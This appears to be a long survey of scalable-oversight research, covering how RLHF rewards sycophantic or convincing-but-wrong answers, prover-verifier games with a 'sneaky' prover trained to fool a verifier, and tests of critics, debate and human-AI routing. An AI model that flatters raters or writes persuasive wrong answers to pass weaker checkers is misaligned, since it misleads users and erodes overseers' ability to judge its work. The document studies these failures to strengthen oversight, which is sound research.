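Wen and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people approved flawed answers because the answers were assertive, long or sycophantic, meaning that they flattered or agreed with the person asking. In a 2023 experiment by Singhal and colleagues, a policy trained on a reward model of Stack Exchange votes produced longer but worse answers. The evidence that training makes models sycophantic enough to fool people is less direct. In the best-known human tests, also from 2023, Sharma and colleagues explicitly told the model to deceive people. Those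 tests can show that people are vulnerable to such answers, but not that ordinary training would produce them.

Raters are sometimes right to prefer a certain style. Lambert argues that RLHF is best understood through the changes it makes to a model's style, and developers often want answers that are warmer or better organised. The preference becomes a problem when raters treat style as evidence of correctness.

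Even a slight bias of this kind can have a large effect after training. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses how a bias in preference data skews the reward and, through it, the policy's behaviour. A standard RLHF formula gives a sense of the size of this effect. The ideal trained policy multiplies the starting probability of each output by e^(R/β), then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Here R is the output's reward and β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting policy.

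Suppose raters choose the answer that agrees with them 55% of the time when two answers are otherwise equally good, which makes agreement worth 0.2 points of reward. Suppose also that, without this bonus, the policy would agree with users 30% of the time. The bonus multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(0.2/β):

| Strength of the penalty (β) | Odds of agreement multiplied by | Share of answers that agree |
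|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 34% |
| 0.2 | 2.7 | 54% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 76% |

The raters' bias is the same in every row. The calculation assumes that the reward model learns the bias exactly and that training reaches the ideal policy. In practice, a reward model may exaggerate the bias or miss it, and training may stop early.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) measured several kinds of misleading language before and after RLHF, including empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and "paltering" (misleading someone with literally true statements). After training, more than 80% of responses received the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase, while every kind of misleading language became more common in a marketplace test set. The ratings measured satisfaction, not whether evaluators could identify misleading claims, so they do not show that evaluators became worse judges.

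Asking for the rating later may help. In the human study for *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, 2025), people used an AI assistant's advice to decide whether to buy a product and immediately rated their satisfaction. Some then learned how the decision would have turned out and rated their satisfaction again. The RLHS method trains models on feedback given after the outcome has been simulated. On tasks outside the training domain, these models did better on every measure used than both the original model and models trained on immediate ratings. The method suits advice whose consequences soon become clear. It helps less with a scientific argument whose error might not be found for years, and it depends on the simulator predicting outcomes accurately.

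### When correct solutions become hard to follow

The flawed rewards in Wen and colleagues' experiments favoured outputs that looked right. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, found that a reward for correct answers alone can also make a rater's job harder. At OpenAI, they trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics and checked only its final answers. The solutions grew longer because the model began to solve each problem in several ways. Late in training they were largely unintelligible, even when the answer was right.

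Contractors had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct. They judged the starting model's solutions reliably, but were slower and less accurate with the trained model's. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), reports that they made nearly twice as many errors. The decline was greatest on problems the model often got wrong, where checking is most useful.

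This human study was larger than the one by Wen and colleagues. Seventy-five contractors took part, and the researchers had almost 16,000 judgements after excluding four contractors who did no better than chance. The contractors saw equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions from each version of the model, so the extra errors don't reflect a change in how often the model was right. However, the main comparison uses overall accuracy, which doesn't distinguish accepting wrong solutions from rejecting correct ones.

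The result seems to conflict with the control experiment by Wen and colleagues, where training on true correctness made programmers' confidence a better guide to whether a program worked. The results may differ because the programming raters read the same code that had to pass the tests, whereas the reward in mathematics depended on the final number, and the explanation could take any form that helped the model reach it. Length may also have mattered, since the programs had to be short while the mathematical solutions eventually reached the maximum length allowed.

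### How prover-verifier training works

Legibility describes how easily a less capable judge can tell whether an output is correct by reading it. To preserve it, Kirchner and colleagues trained a large model, the prover, to write solutions that a much smaller model, the verifier, could check. They adapted the idea from earlier work on games between provers and verifiers. Training goes through several rounds:

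1. The developer collects correct and incorrect solutions from the prover, using an answer key to tell them apart.
2. The verifier learns to give correct solutions higher scores than incorrect ones.
3. The prover learns to play two roles, and a prompt tells it which one to play. In the helpful role it should write correct solutions that convince the verifier. In the sneaky role it should write incorrect solutions that convince the verifier.
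4. The developer adds the new solutions, including the successful tricks, to the collection and trains a new verifier from the same starting point. The prover also starts afresh, and steps 3 and 4 repeat.

In step 2, the verifier learns as an RLHF reward model does, except that an answer key picks the better solution in each pair. It minimises the loss

−log P

where P is the probability of preferring the correct solution, calculated from the two scores with the Bradley–Terry formula. A further small penalty keeps the scores close to zero. If the two solutions score the same, the loss is about 0.69. If the correct one scores three points higher, it falls to about 0.05.

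In step 3, the prover writes a batch of solutions to the same problem in the same role. Let V′ be a solution's score minus the average score for its batch. The reward is then:

| Role and solution | V′ above zero | V′ zero or below |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful, correct | V′ | −1 |
| Helpful, incorrect | −V′ | −1 |
| Sneaky, incorrect | V′ | −1 |
| Sneaky, correct | −V′ | −1 |

The rule in the table puts being convincing ahead of being correct. In the helpful role, a correct solution that scores below average earns −1, while an incorrect one that scores 0.3 above average earns −0.3. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a rule that gave a fixed penalty to every solution whose correctness didn't match its role. Under that rule, the helpful and sneaky solutions quickly developed different styles. They suspected that the verifier then learned to recognise the style instead of checking the mathematics,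 much as a hurried person might. With the rule in the table, a small classifier could easily tell the roles apart in the first round but did little better than chance in the last.

The method also depended on the gap in size between the two models, measured by the computation used in their initial training. Verifiers between about 1/1,000 and 1/60 of the prover's size worked well. When the verifier was 1/10,000 of the prover's size, training became unstable and the prover wrote poor solutions that were hard to follow. When the two were the same size, the prover solved problems well, but its solutions were again hard to follow and the verifier did not become harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that the smallest verifier may have been unable to check the work at all, and that a sneaky prover may find it easier to predict the mistakes of a verifier much like itself. They could not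 rule out that different training settings would have helped.

### Whether people can check the results

This training used no human judgements, but over successive rounds contractors became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's work. By the end, they judged it about as accurately as the starting model's work, even though the prover now solved considerably more problems. Kirchner and colleagues were surprised that what helped a small model check solutions also helped people.

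The evidence on solutions written to mislead is weaker. It comes from an earlier pilot, in which people's accuracy on the sneaky prover's solutions fell from round to round. The pilot had only ten raters, who had a minute per solution. They saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or tiredness could have affected the results, and Kirchner and colleagues call the pilot potentially flawed for this reason. In the main study, they randomised which solutions each contractor judged, but those solutions came from the helpful prover and from models with no instruction to mislead. The evidence that the method helps people is therefore strongest for models that are trying to be clear and correct, though overseers may need the most help with models that aren't trying to be.

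A related training scheme rewarded the prover for high verifier scores, whether its answers were right or wrong, and updated the verifier after each round. This made verifiers harder to fool in some respects. However, the same pilot found no significant improvement in people's accuracy, so a more robust AI judge does not necessarily make outputs easier for people to judge.

OpenAI reports that prover-verifier training made solutions more legible but improved accuracy half as much as training for correct answers alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this shortfall a "legibility tax". They acknowledge that their comparison may overstate it, because the model had to use the same text to work out its answer and to explain it to the verifier. They could also have stopped the correctness-only training earlier, when its solutions were less accurate but easier to read, although they knew of no principled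 way to decide when to stop.

The method needs an answer key during training, and Kirchner and colleagues tested it on one set of fairly easy problems. Most adults could solve these grade-school problems themselves if they had more than 45 seconds, and clear solutions help them use their time well. The experiments don't test whether clear solutions would help someone judge a proof that they could not follow at any speed.

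### Separating solving from explaining

Kirchner and colleagues suggested using one model to solve a problem and another to explain the solution. Kim and Lee (2026) did this in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. They trained a solver only for correct answers, then froze it. A second model, the translator, learned to rewrite the solver's work in a form that a smaller verifier could check. In its faithful role, the translator had to keep the solver's answer. In its sneaky role, it received the correct answer and had to argue convincingly for a different one.

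| Model | Correct answers on the test problems |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier training | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so legibility training barely reduced accuracy. The gap between the last two rows may exaggerate the advantage of separating the tasks. Kim and Lee point out that the prover in the ordinary game had no chance to reason before writing its solution, which could have lowered its score. Their models were also small, with 7 billion parameters for the solver and translator and 1.5 billion for the verifier.

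They did not test the translations on people, and observed only that the text became shorter and better structured as training went on. A faithful translation also keeps the solver's mistakes, which here affected about 43% of the problems. The scheme helps an overseer only if those mistakes are easier to find in the translation than in the original. A tidy explanation could make them harder to find if it left out a step that would have revealed the error.

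People seem to find rewritten reasoning easier to understand. In user studies for *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), separate groups rated four kinds of text: the raw reasoning of DeepSeek R1, a model trained to reason at length; summaries of that reasoning; explanations written afterwards; and verifiably correct reasoning generated by an algorithm. The algorithm's reasoning received the highest ratings for comprehensibility and related qualities, followed by the summaries and explanations, and then the raw reasoning. These ratings measure how clear the text seemed to participants, and readers who feel that they understand an argument may still miss its mistakes. In the study by Wen and colleagues, some of the arguments that misled readers had seemed clear too, and one reader described an argument for a wrong answer as "relevant and logical".

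## Experiments with raters helped by assistants, critics and debaters

The raters in both 2024 studies worked alone. An AI assistant might have supplied facts they lacked or pointed out mistakes, but it might also have persuaded them to accept more wrong answers. To see which effect is larger, researchers have given people AI help with questions they find hard and scored their final judgements against gold labels.

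### The sandwiching design

Nobody could mark the results of an experiment in which the policy was more capable than every person. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, suggested a way around this called sandwiching, in which the model's ability lies between that of two groups of people. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, describe the roles:

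- The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model. They may not consult the experts or anything the experts have written.
- The model has most of the knowledge the task needs, but does not reliably use it well.
- The experts stay away until the end, when they mark the result.

In Cotra's example, people without medical training try to make a language model give only sound medical advice. The model has absorbed more medical research than any one doctor, along with outdated studies and uninformed posts. Doctors then check how well the non-experts did. If a method lets non-experts succeed at many such tasks on the first attempt, that is some reason to trust it where no experts exist.

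Bowman and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, tried a simplified version. The non-experts could chat with the model but not retrain it, and an answer key replaced the experts. Participants answered multiple-choice questions from two datasets. MMLU consists largely of practice exam questions, some at professional level, so participants were limited by their knowledge. QuALITY asks about stories of around 5,000 words, which take 15 to 30 minutes to read. Participants had five minutes, so they were limited by time rather than by their ability to understand the story.

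| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, using the best of 20 attempts at step-by-step reasoning | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, voting by confidence | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, or readers with no time limit (earlier estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the model scored much higher than the model did alone or than they did without help, but only four people worked on each task. Bowman and colleagues had hired five per task and dropped one from each group for scoring far above the rest without help (84% and 89%). This was reasonable because the design requires non-experts, but it also removed the people who had the least to gain from the model.

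Participants also saw the right answer after each question, which let them learn when to trust the model. An overseer of a more capable policy would not get that feedback. Even with it, participants were sometimes confidently wrong. The group vote reached the highest possible confidence, 99%, on 84 of the 100 MMLU questions, but only 81% of those answers were right.

### Where the gains came from

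Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, examined the transcripts to see how people had used the model. On MMLU, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when they ended up with the right answer and 5.6 when they ended up with a wrong one. They did best on questions where they sent none. Recchia and colleagues suggest that much of the gain came from participants answering a question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise accepting the model's.

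The message counts are weak evidence for this, because a hard question is likely to produce a long conversation and a wrong answer. A rough calculation from the published scores makes the explanation more plausible. If people know some answers and guess among four options on the rest, they must know about 43% to score 57.2%. If they answer those themselves and accept the model's answers to the other 57%, they score 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572, or about 76%, compared with the actual score of 75.4%. The calculation assumes that people can tell what they know, and that the model does equally well on the questions they don't know.

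The QuALITY results fit the explanation less well. The same calculation predicts 72% accuracy, below the actual 76.8%, and Recchia and colleagues found no link between conversation length and accuracy on QuALITY. Participants told Bowman and colleagues that they used the model to find quotations, which they then looked up in the story. Checking quotations this way is closer to real oversight, because it lets a person reject an answer that the text doesn't support.

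The simple strategy becomes less useful as models improve. If the model were right 95% of the time and people still knew 43% of the answers, the two together would score about 97%, so the gain over the model alone would shrink from 18 points to 2. People would still accept every mistake the model made on questions they couldn't answer, which are the ones where oversight matters most.

### Checking an answer that is probably right

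Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments with questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. Each question had two possible answers. The model's answer was right 75% of the time, so a person who always agreed with it would score 75%.

In the preliminary experiment, 192 people answered four questions each and could ask GPT-3.5 whatever they liked. The longer version of the paper, *Confirmation bias* (2025), reports that they scored 55% before talking to the model and 71% afterwards. They would have scored higher still if they had copied the model's answers.

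Each person had one question that the model had originally answered wrong. People reached the right answer in only 72 of these 192 cases (37.5%), which is worse than tossing a coin. In 20 of the 72, the model had switched to the right answer during the conversation. In 40, the person got the model to contradict itself, worked out the answer by questioning the model in several ways, or both. Catching contradictions will help less with models that make consistent mistakes.

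Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. They scored 73%, against 69% for the others, but the planned tests found no reliable overall benefit. In an exploratory analysis, participants who had read the arguments were more accurate than the others when the model's answer was wrong.

The main experiment gave people more time and better sources. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each, in these steps:

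1. The participant estimated how likely each answer was to be right.
2. The participant read GPT-4's answer and explanation, knowing that such answers were usually but not always correct, and gave a new estimate.
3. The participant spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without using generative AI.
4. The participant gave a final estimate.

Half of the participants also received six questions, written by GPT-4, to guide their research into its answer. They scored 73% and the others scored 74%, which was not a significant difference. Neither group did better than it would have by always agreeing with GPT-4. Where GPT-4's answer was wrong, specialists judged that only 39% of its guiding questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right one.

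Participants in both groups were on average more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers after their research than before it. Many had found nothing that contradicted the answer and took this as confirmation. The strength of that confirmation depends on how often the research would have exposed a mistake. If people catch only one wrong answer in five by reading for 20 minutes, then someone who was 75% confident in an answer should be only about 79% confident after finding no contradiction.

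These participants had internet access, so their difficulty was partly a lack of ability. Some reported that they could not understand the legal material they found, and one wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". Recchia and colleagues stress that they tested two simple forms of help, and that their results are little evidence about stronger ones. They recommend a tougher baseline called open consultancy, in which the model chooses which answer to argue for. They knew of no published test with human judges and a leading model in which any oversight method had beaten this baseline.

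### Critiques of summaries

A critic has a narrower job than an assistant. It points to a possible flaw in an answer, and the rater decides whether the flaw is real. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained models to critique summaries of stories and articles. Labellers then wrote as many critiques of each summary as they could, either without help or after seeing eight critiques by the model, which they could adopt or edit.

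Some of the summaries contained a flaw that another labeller had planted and tried to make hard to notice. Labellers found this flaw 27% of the time without help and 45% of the time with the model's critiques. The number of valid critiques they wrote per summary rose from 0.62 without help to 0.96 with help. The share of their critiques that were valid stayed about the same (73% without help, 71% with help), so the number of invalid critiques also rose, from roughly 0.23 to 0.39 per summary.

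The labellers could have done this task unaided. They had no time limit, although they were told to read only as much of the text as they needed. The critiques therefore made them more thorough rather than making up for a lack of ability. Even with help, they missed more than half of the planted flaws.

### Flaws a model detects but does not explain

A critic can only help with flaws that it puts into words. To test whether models detect flaws that they don't explain, Saunders and colleagues compared two ways of choosing between a pair of answers by the same model. In the first, the model estimated how likely each answer was to contain a flaw, and the researchers kept the answer with the lower estimate. In the second, the model critiqued each answer, people judged how serious each critique was, and the researchers kept the answer with the less serious critique. If the first method selects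 better answers, the model is detecting flaws that its critiques don't convey.

The estimates picked better answers than the critiques did for summaries, and the size of this gap did not change consistently as the models grew. The estimates also did better on a logic puzzle in which every condition in a list must hold. The critiques did better on addition and a reading test. One advantage of the critique method is that the model can suggest a flaw it is unsure about, because people check each critique and decide for themselves.

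The gap may not all be knowledge that the model fails to share. Saunders and colleagues point out that a model might recognise a careless labeller's writing style and predict a flaw without knowing what it is. They also did not train their models with reinforcement learning, which could narrow or widen the gap. Still, a rater should not assume an answer is sound because a model's critique identifies no flaws, even if the model can often recognise a bad answer.

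Larger models gave answers that were harder to criticise, but in these experiments their skill at criticism grew faster than the difficulty, so they were better at criticising their own answers. Saunders and colleagues saw no strong reason to expect this to hold in general.

### Critiques of computer code

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, applied the idea to more realistic work. At OpenAI, they trained a model from the GPT-4 family, which they called CriticGPT, to review code written by ChatGPT. They needed gold labels for code that had no answer key, so they had contractors create them:

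1. A contractor edited a program by ChatGPT to add a subtle bug, and described the bug as if a reviewer had found it. The contractor was also asked to confirm that an existing AI critic missed the bug at least once in three tries.
2. The contractor ranked several critiques of the edited program, knowing where the bug was.
3. The researchers used the rankings to train CriticGPT with RLHF.

The known bugs mattered for training as well as testing. Contractors agreed less often about which critique was better when nobody had told them what was wrong with the program, and critics trained only on comparisons made without that information performed much worse in automated tests.

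CriticGPT caught substantially more of the added bugs than human reviewers did. The reviewers came from the group that supplied ChatGPT's training data, had a median of five years' experience with Python, and took about 50 minutes per program. McAleese and colleagues think the reviewers missed bugs mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, and to a lesser extent because they did not know particular code libraries. Some of the bugs were also hard to find. For mistakes that ChatGPT had made and a person had already caught once, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critique to a human one 63% of the time.

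CriticGPT also raised more false alarms than people did, including bugs that did not exist and trivial complaints. When reviewers started from CriticGPT's critique and could delete, edit or add comments, their reviews were much more complete than those of people working alone. These assisted reviews were about as complete as CriticGPT's and contained fewer false alarms. In this experiment, people contributed mainly by removing bad criticisms.

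A reviewer's ability to reject a critic's false warnings matters most when serious bugs are rare. In an invented example, 10 of 100 programs have a serious bug. A critic flags 8 of those and 20 of the 90 sound programs, so 20 of its 28 warnings are false. If a reviewer rejects 15 of the false warnings and one of the real ones, 7 of the remaining 12 are real.

McAleese and colleagues could also adjust the balance between catching bugs and raising false alarms. They generated many critiques of each program and chose the one with the highest total of its reward-model score and a bonus for each passage it criticised. A larger bonus produced longer critiques that caught more bugs but raised more false alarms. They did not know which balance would be best for training a policy, because testing each setting would have required a separate, expensive round of training.

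In a further test, CriticGPT critiqued ChatGPT training examples that a contractor had rated flawless, most of which had nothing to do with code. When it reported a problem, a second contractor reviewed the answer with the critique in view, and in 24% of these cases found a flaw that substantially lowered the rating. When second contractors rechecked flawless-rated answers without critiques, they gave similarly low ratings 6% of the time.

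The fourfold difference may have arisen because the critic picked out answers that were more likely to be bad, showed contractors flaws they would have missed, or persuaded them to give harsher ratings. The training examples had no gold labels to separate these explanations. CriticGPT did at least lead people to change their minds about answers that had already passed human review, which makes it useful for choosing answers to review again.

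### Debates about a text the judge has not read

A critic argues only against an answer, while a debate gives the judge a case for each side. The first tests of debate with human judges used the QuALITY stories. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns did not help people answer questions about the stories. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, attribute this null result to the shortness of the debates and to people not having full access to the information.

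Later experiments with these stories were more successful. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues found that judges who could not see the story did better with debaters who could see it than with a single consultant, who argued for one answer that was wrong half the time. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues reported similar gains with language models as the debaters. Human judges in that experiment reached up to 88% accuracy, according to *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025).

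Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the models were. More persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, but more persuasive consultants made them less accurate, because judges agreed with them more often whether or not the consultant was right. Persuasiveness seems to help the judge when an opponent can reply.

In all of these experiments the judges lacked information. They could have understood the story if they had read it, since readers without a time limit scored 93.5%. If two debaters disagree about why a character left the ship, one of them can quote the sentence that explains it, which gives the judge the missing information. But a judge who lacks the ability to follow a proof gains little from seeing the disputed line. The QuALITY debates did not test whether debaters can break a step the judge cannot follow into parts the judge can assess.

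### Debates about contested claims

Rahman and colleagues studied people who might already have made up their minds. They recruited 68 judges, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, and asked them whether claims were true, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical masks. The gold labels came from comparing the claims with scientific articles. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant over three rounds, and judges could question it. It had reference sources to cite, so part of its advantage over the judges came from access to information.

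Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. With a consultant, accuracy went from 61.4% to 60.0%. This average hides two large and opposite effects, which appear when the 448 consultancy sessions are divided by whether the consultant was right:

| Consultant's position | Judges right before | Judges right after |
|---|---|---|
| Correct (218 sessions) | 62% | 84% |
| Wrong (230 sessions) | 61% | 37% |

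Judges mostly followed the consultant. By coincidence, the 37% in the bottom row is almost the same as the score Recchia and colleagues found when GPT-3.5's original answer was wrong.

In the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, debate improved accuracy by about 7 points both for people with mainstream views and for sceptics. Consultancy made the mainstream group less accurate and the sceptics slightly more accurate, which is why debate's advantage over consultancy was larger in the mainstream group. Rahman and colleagues emphasise this larger advantage, a 15.2-point difference in final accuracy. The 4.7-point advantage among sceptics was not statistically significant.

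The result also depends on how often the consultant is wrong. By the table's figures, judges would be equally accurate with either method if the consultant were right about 70% of the time. A consultant who was right 90% of the time would bring judges to about 79% accuracy, compared with 70.1% for debate. Judges who knew the consultant was that reliable would probably follow it even more closely. A developer who looked only at average accuracy might then prefer the consultant, although judges would accept most of its wrong answers. This is why Recchia and colleagues want new methods to compete with a model that chooses its own answer.

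### Debates with nothing hidden

Carro and colleagues relied on a difference in capability between Claude Opus 4.5, which argued both sides, and members of the public who knew little about the topics. The debaters had no private text. Across all conditions, 507 people took part. The questions covered ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well. For instance, someone who believes that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed might have to judge whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an established market or supported early research.

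Each judge chose between two statements, read a debate with three turns of at most 100 words per side, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a separate group, judges who had a single consultant instead of a debate finished at about 49%, slightly lower than they started. The debate group started below chance and so had more mistakes to correct, so its gain of 16 points may be somewhat larger than it would be elsewhere. The difference in final accuracy between the two groups, about 9 points, is a fairer comparison.

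Debate therefore helped people even without a hidden text, but they were still wrong about 42% of the time. Confident judges were right more often. Among all the judges who had read a debate on the question they were asked, including those in discussion groups, 61.3% were right, compared with 75.0% of those who were at least 85% confident. Only 27.6% of the judgements were that confident. Combining judges' answers also helped. When groups voted, with each vote weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussing the debate with other people did not improve accuracy further.

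This is a better test of a capability gap than the QuALITY experiments, but the gap was still mostly in knowledge. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that the questions were difficult because of their subject matter and did not require long chains of reasoning. A judge who knew that Concorde had carried passengers could have answered some of them without a debate. The gold labels are also less certain than usual, because the researchers wrote the statements themselves and did not have specialists verify them. They also showed the same debates to AI judges, with mixed results.

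### What short tasks with known answers leave untested

The researchers could score these judgements because they had an answer key, a planted mistake or reference sources. Someone could therefore have solved each task, or at least recognised the flaw, without the model's help, even though the raters were less capable than the model under the conditions of the experiment. Success on such tasks is some evidence that a method will work on questions beyond any expert, but anyone who applies the results to those questions is still assuming that they carry over.

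The tasks were also short. The longest individual checks took about an hour, and McAleese and colleagues tested single pieces of code rather than projects with many files. A few hundred words of debate leave little room for the long arguments that Barnes and Christiano describe, in which neither side can find the fatal mistake. A rater who performs well on a single question might become less careful after months of advice that is nearly always right.

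Finally, these experiments measured how much assistance helped raters judge a fixed set of outputs, and did not train a policy on the assisted judgements. McAleese and colleagues assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better policy, but noted that a critic might introduce consistent biases of its own. The share of planted flaws or added bugs that a rater and a critic catch before training does not measure how often a policy trained on their verdicts would make the mistakes that both miss.

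## Experiments that divide cases between human and AI raters

When Recchia and colleagues asked people to check GPT-4's answers, they did no better than if they had always agreed with it. Many experiments outside AI safety had similar results. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with an AI system did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI.

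The outcome of combining people with an AI depended strongly on which did better alone. When people were better, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 standard deviations compared with the AI alone. One experiment used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI accuracy of 73% for several tasks. People identifying birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. People spotting fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was below the AI's own 73%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust the AI. Showing people the AI's explanations or its confidence made no significant difference on average.

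In more than 95% of these systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. The alternative is to let people and the AI work separately and divide the cases between them. This is called routing, or hybridisation in some papers. It can work even when the AI is better on average, but the developer has to know in advance which cases people will judge better.

### How confidence-based routing works

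The usual method relies on the AI rater's own confidence:

1. The AI rater judges the same case many times. Its verdicts can differ because a language model chooses its words partly at random.
2. The most common verdict becomes the AI's answer, and the share of verdicts that agree with it becomes the AI's confidence.
3. If the confidence is above a chosen threshold, the developer keeps the AI's answer.
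4. Otherwise, several people judge the case and the developer uses their majority verdict.

With a threshold of 62%, for example, the AI's answer stands if 47 of 50 verdicts agree (94%), but the case goes to people if only 28 agree (56%).

The change in overall accuracy is

share of cases sent to people × (people's accuracy − AI's accuracy)

where both accuracies refer only to the cases sent to people.

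In a hypothetical example, an AI rater is right on 900 of 1,000 cases and human raters are right on 800. The AI is unsure about 100 of the cases and right on 60 of those. People correct 25 of its 40 mistakes but get 15 cases wrong that the AI got right, so they are right on 70. Sending these 100 cases to people therefore raises the total from 900 to 910.

That gain depends on the AI being less confident where it makes mistakes, and on people making different mistakes from the AI. If the AI's confidence were unrelated to its accuracy, the 100 cases would be an ordinary sample, on which the AI would be right about 90 times and people about 80, so routing them to people would lose about ten correct judgments. If people got the same 40 cases wrong as the AI, they would correct none of its mistakes, and any further mistakes would lower the total.

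### Fact-checking a chatbot's sentences

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) tested routing on 1,918 sentences that Google's chatbot wrote for users in late 2023 and early 2024. Raters judged whether each sentence was accurate. The gold label was the majority verdict of three people trained in fact-checking.

The AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained to split a sentence into claims, search the web, select quotations, reason about each claim and give a verdict. It produced 50 samples per sentence, and badly formatted ones were discarded. The human raters were 475 people from the recruitment site Prolific, who could do their own research online but had not been selected for skill in fact-checking.

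| Who judged the sentences | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One person | 75.1% |
| Majority vote of several people | 80.6% |
| AI rater | 87.7% |
| Routing, with unaided people | 89.3% |
| Routing, with people who saw the AI's search results and quotations | 91.3% |

At a threshold of 62%, routing sent 280 sentences (14.6%) to people. Their majority vote was right on 71.3% of these sentences, compared with 60.5% for the AI. Because only 14.6% of sentences went to people, this 10.8-point advantage raised overall accuracy by 1.6 points. In the last row of the table, people were right on 84.5% of the same sentences, which more than doubled the gain.

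Jain and colleagues chose the threshold using the same sentences they used to measure accuracy, so they may have slightly overestimated the gain. However, a range of thresholds below 74% also gave higher accuracy than the AI alone.

### Help that did not mislead raters

To find out which kind of help worked best on the low-confidence sentences, the researchers split raters into ten groups. One group worked unaided, and each of the others saw a different selection from the AI's output. The table shows the average accuracy of individual raters in three of the groups.

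| What raters saw | AI's verdict was right | AI's verdict was wrong | All 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus the AI's reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

We can calculate the 45% from the other figures in its row. Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts did best when the AI was right, but much worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. Jain and colleagues use the gap when the AI was wrong to measure over-reliance. They also found significant over-reliance when raters saw only the verdict and a confidence figure, even though the interface warned that the verdict could be wrong.

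Raters can accept the AI's verdict without checking it, and about 40% of its verdicts on these sentences were wrong. Quotations leave the conclusion to the rater, and they can help even when the AI has misjudged the sentence, because it may have found the right source but drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

Search results without selected quotations made no significant difference. Two opposing write-ups, similar to a one-turn debate, also made no significant difference, perhaps because they were so long that raters ignored them. Offering to double raters' pay if they reached 80% accuracy did not reduce their over-reliance on the AI's verdicts.

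The evidence for quotations is inconclusive. The improvement from 67.3% to 73.3% had a p-value of 0.023, but the researchers compared nine kinds of help with the unaided group. If no kind of help worked and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value that low would be about 19%.

### How practice changed the results

The researchers later repeated the comparison with the same pool of raters, many of whom now had practice. Unaided individuals were right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1% in the first round. On the 280 low-confidence sentences, they scored 74.1%. Search results and quotations no longer helped significantly, and showing raters the AI's full output, with its verdict and confidence, lowered accuracy to 70.0%.

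Practised raters had probably learned to find the evidence that the assistant used to supply. The AI's verdicts on these sentences had not improved, so raters lost more accuracy by following those verdicts as their own judgment got better.

Much of the apparent benefit of the quotations may have come from practice. The raters who produced the 91.3% result could have taken part in earlier rounds, while those who produced the 89.3% result were new to the experiments. In the later round, when both groups had experienced raters, routing reached 90.3% with unaided people and 90.5% with people who saw quotations. Routing still outperformed the AI alone by 2.6 points.

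### Nine kinds of question

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether routing works beyond fact-checking. Its 1,886 questions came from nine sources and included factual questions, questions about long stories, graduate-level science and logic puzzles. Three of the sources contained conversations or records of an AI assistant's work, and raters had to say whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously.

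GPT-5-mini answered each question 20 times and stated its confidence each time. The researchers left out one source of questions, on which the model scored 98.3%. They used 40% of the remaining questions to calibrate confidence and set thresholds, and tested on the other 952. The majority vote of human raters was right on 49.9% of these, GPT-5-mini on 68.9%, and the best method for routing questions between them on 69.3%.

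The improvement over the AI amounts to about four questions. Xu and colleagues estimated that their experiment had only a 5.4% chance of detecting an effect that small, so it does not show whether routing helped. People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so perfect routing could have added about nine percentage points. But the methods they tested kept the AI's answer on 93–99% of questions and found very few of the ones where only people were right.

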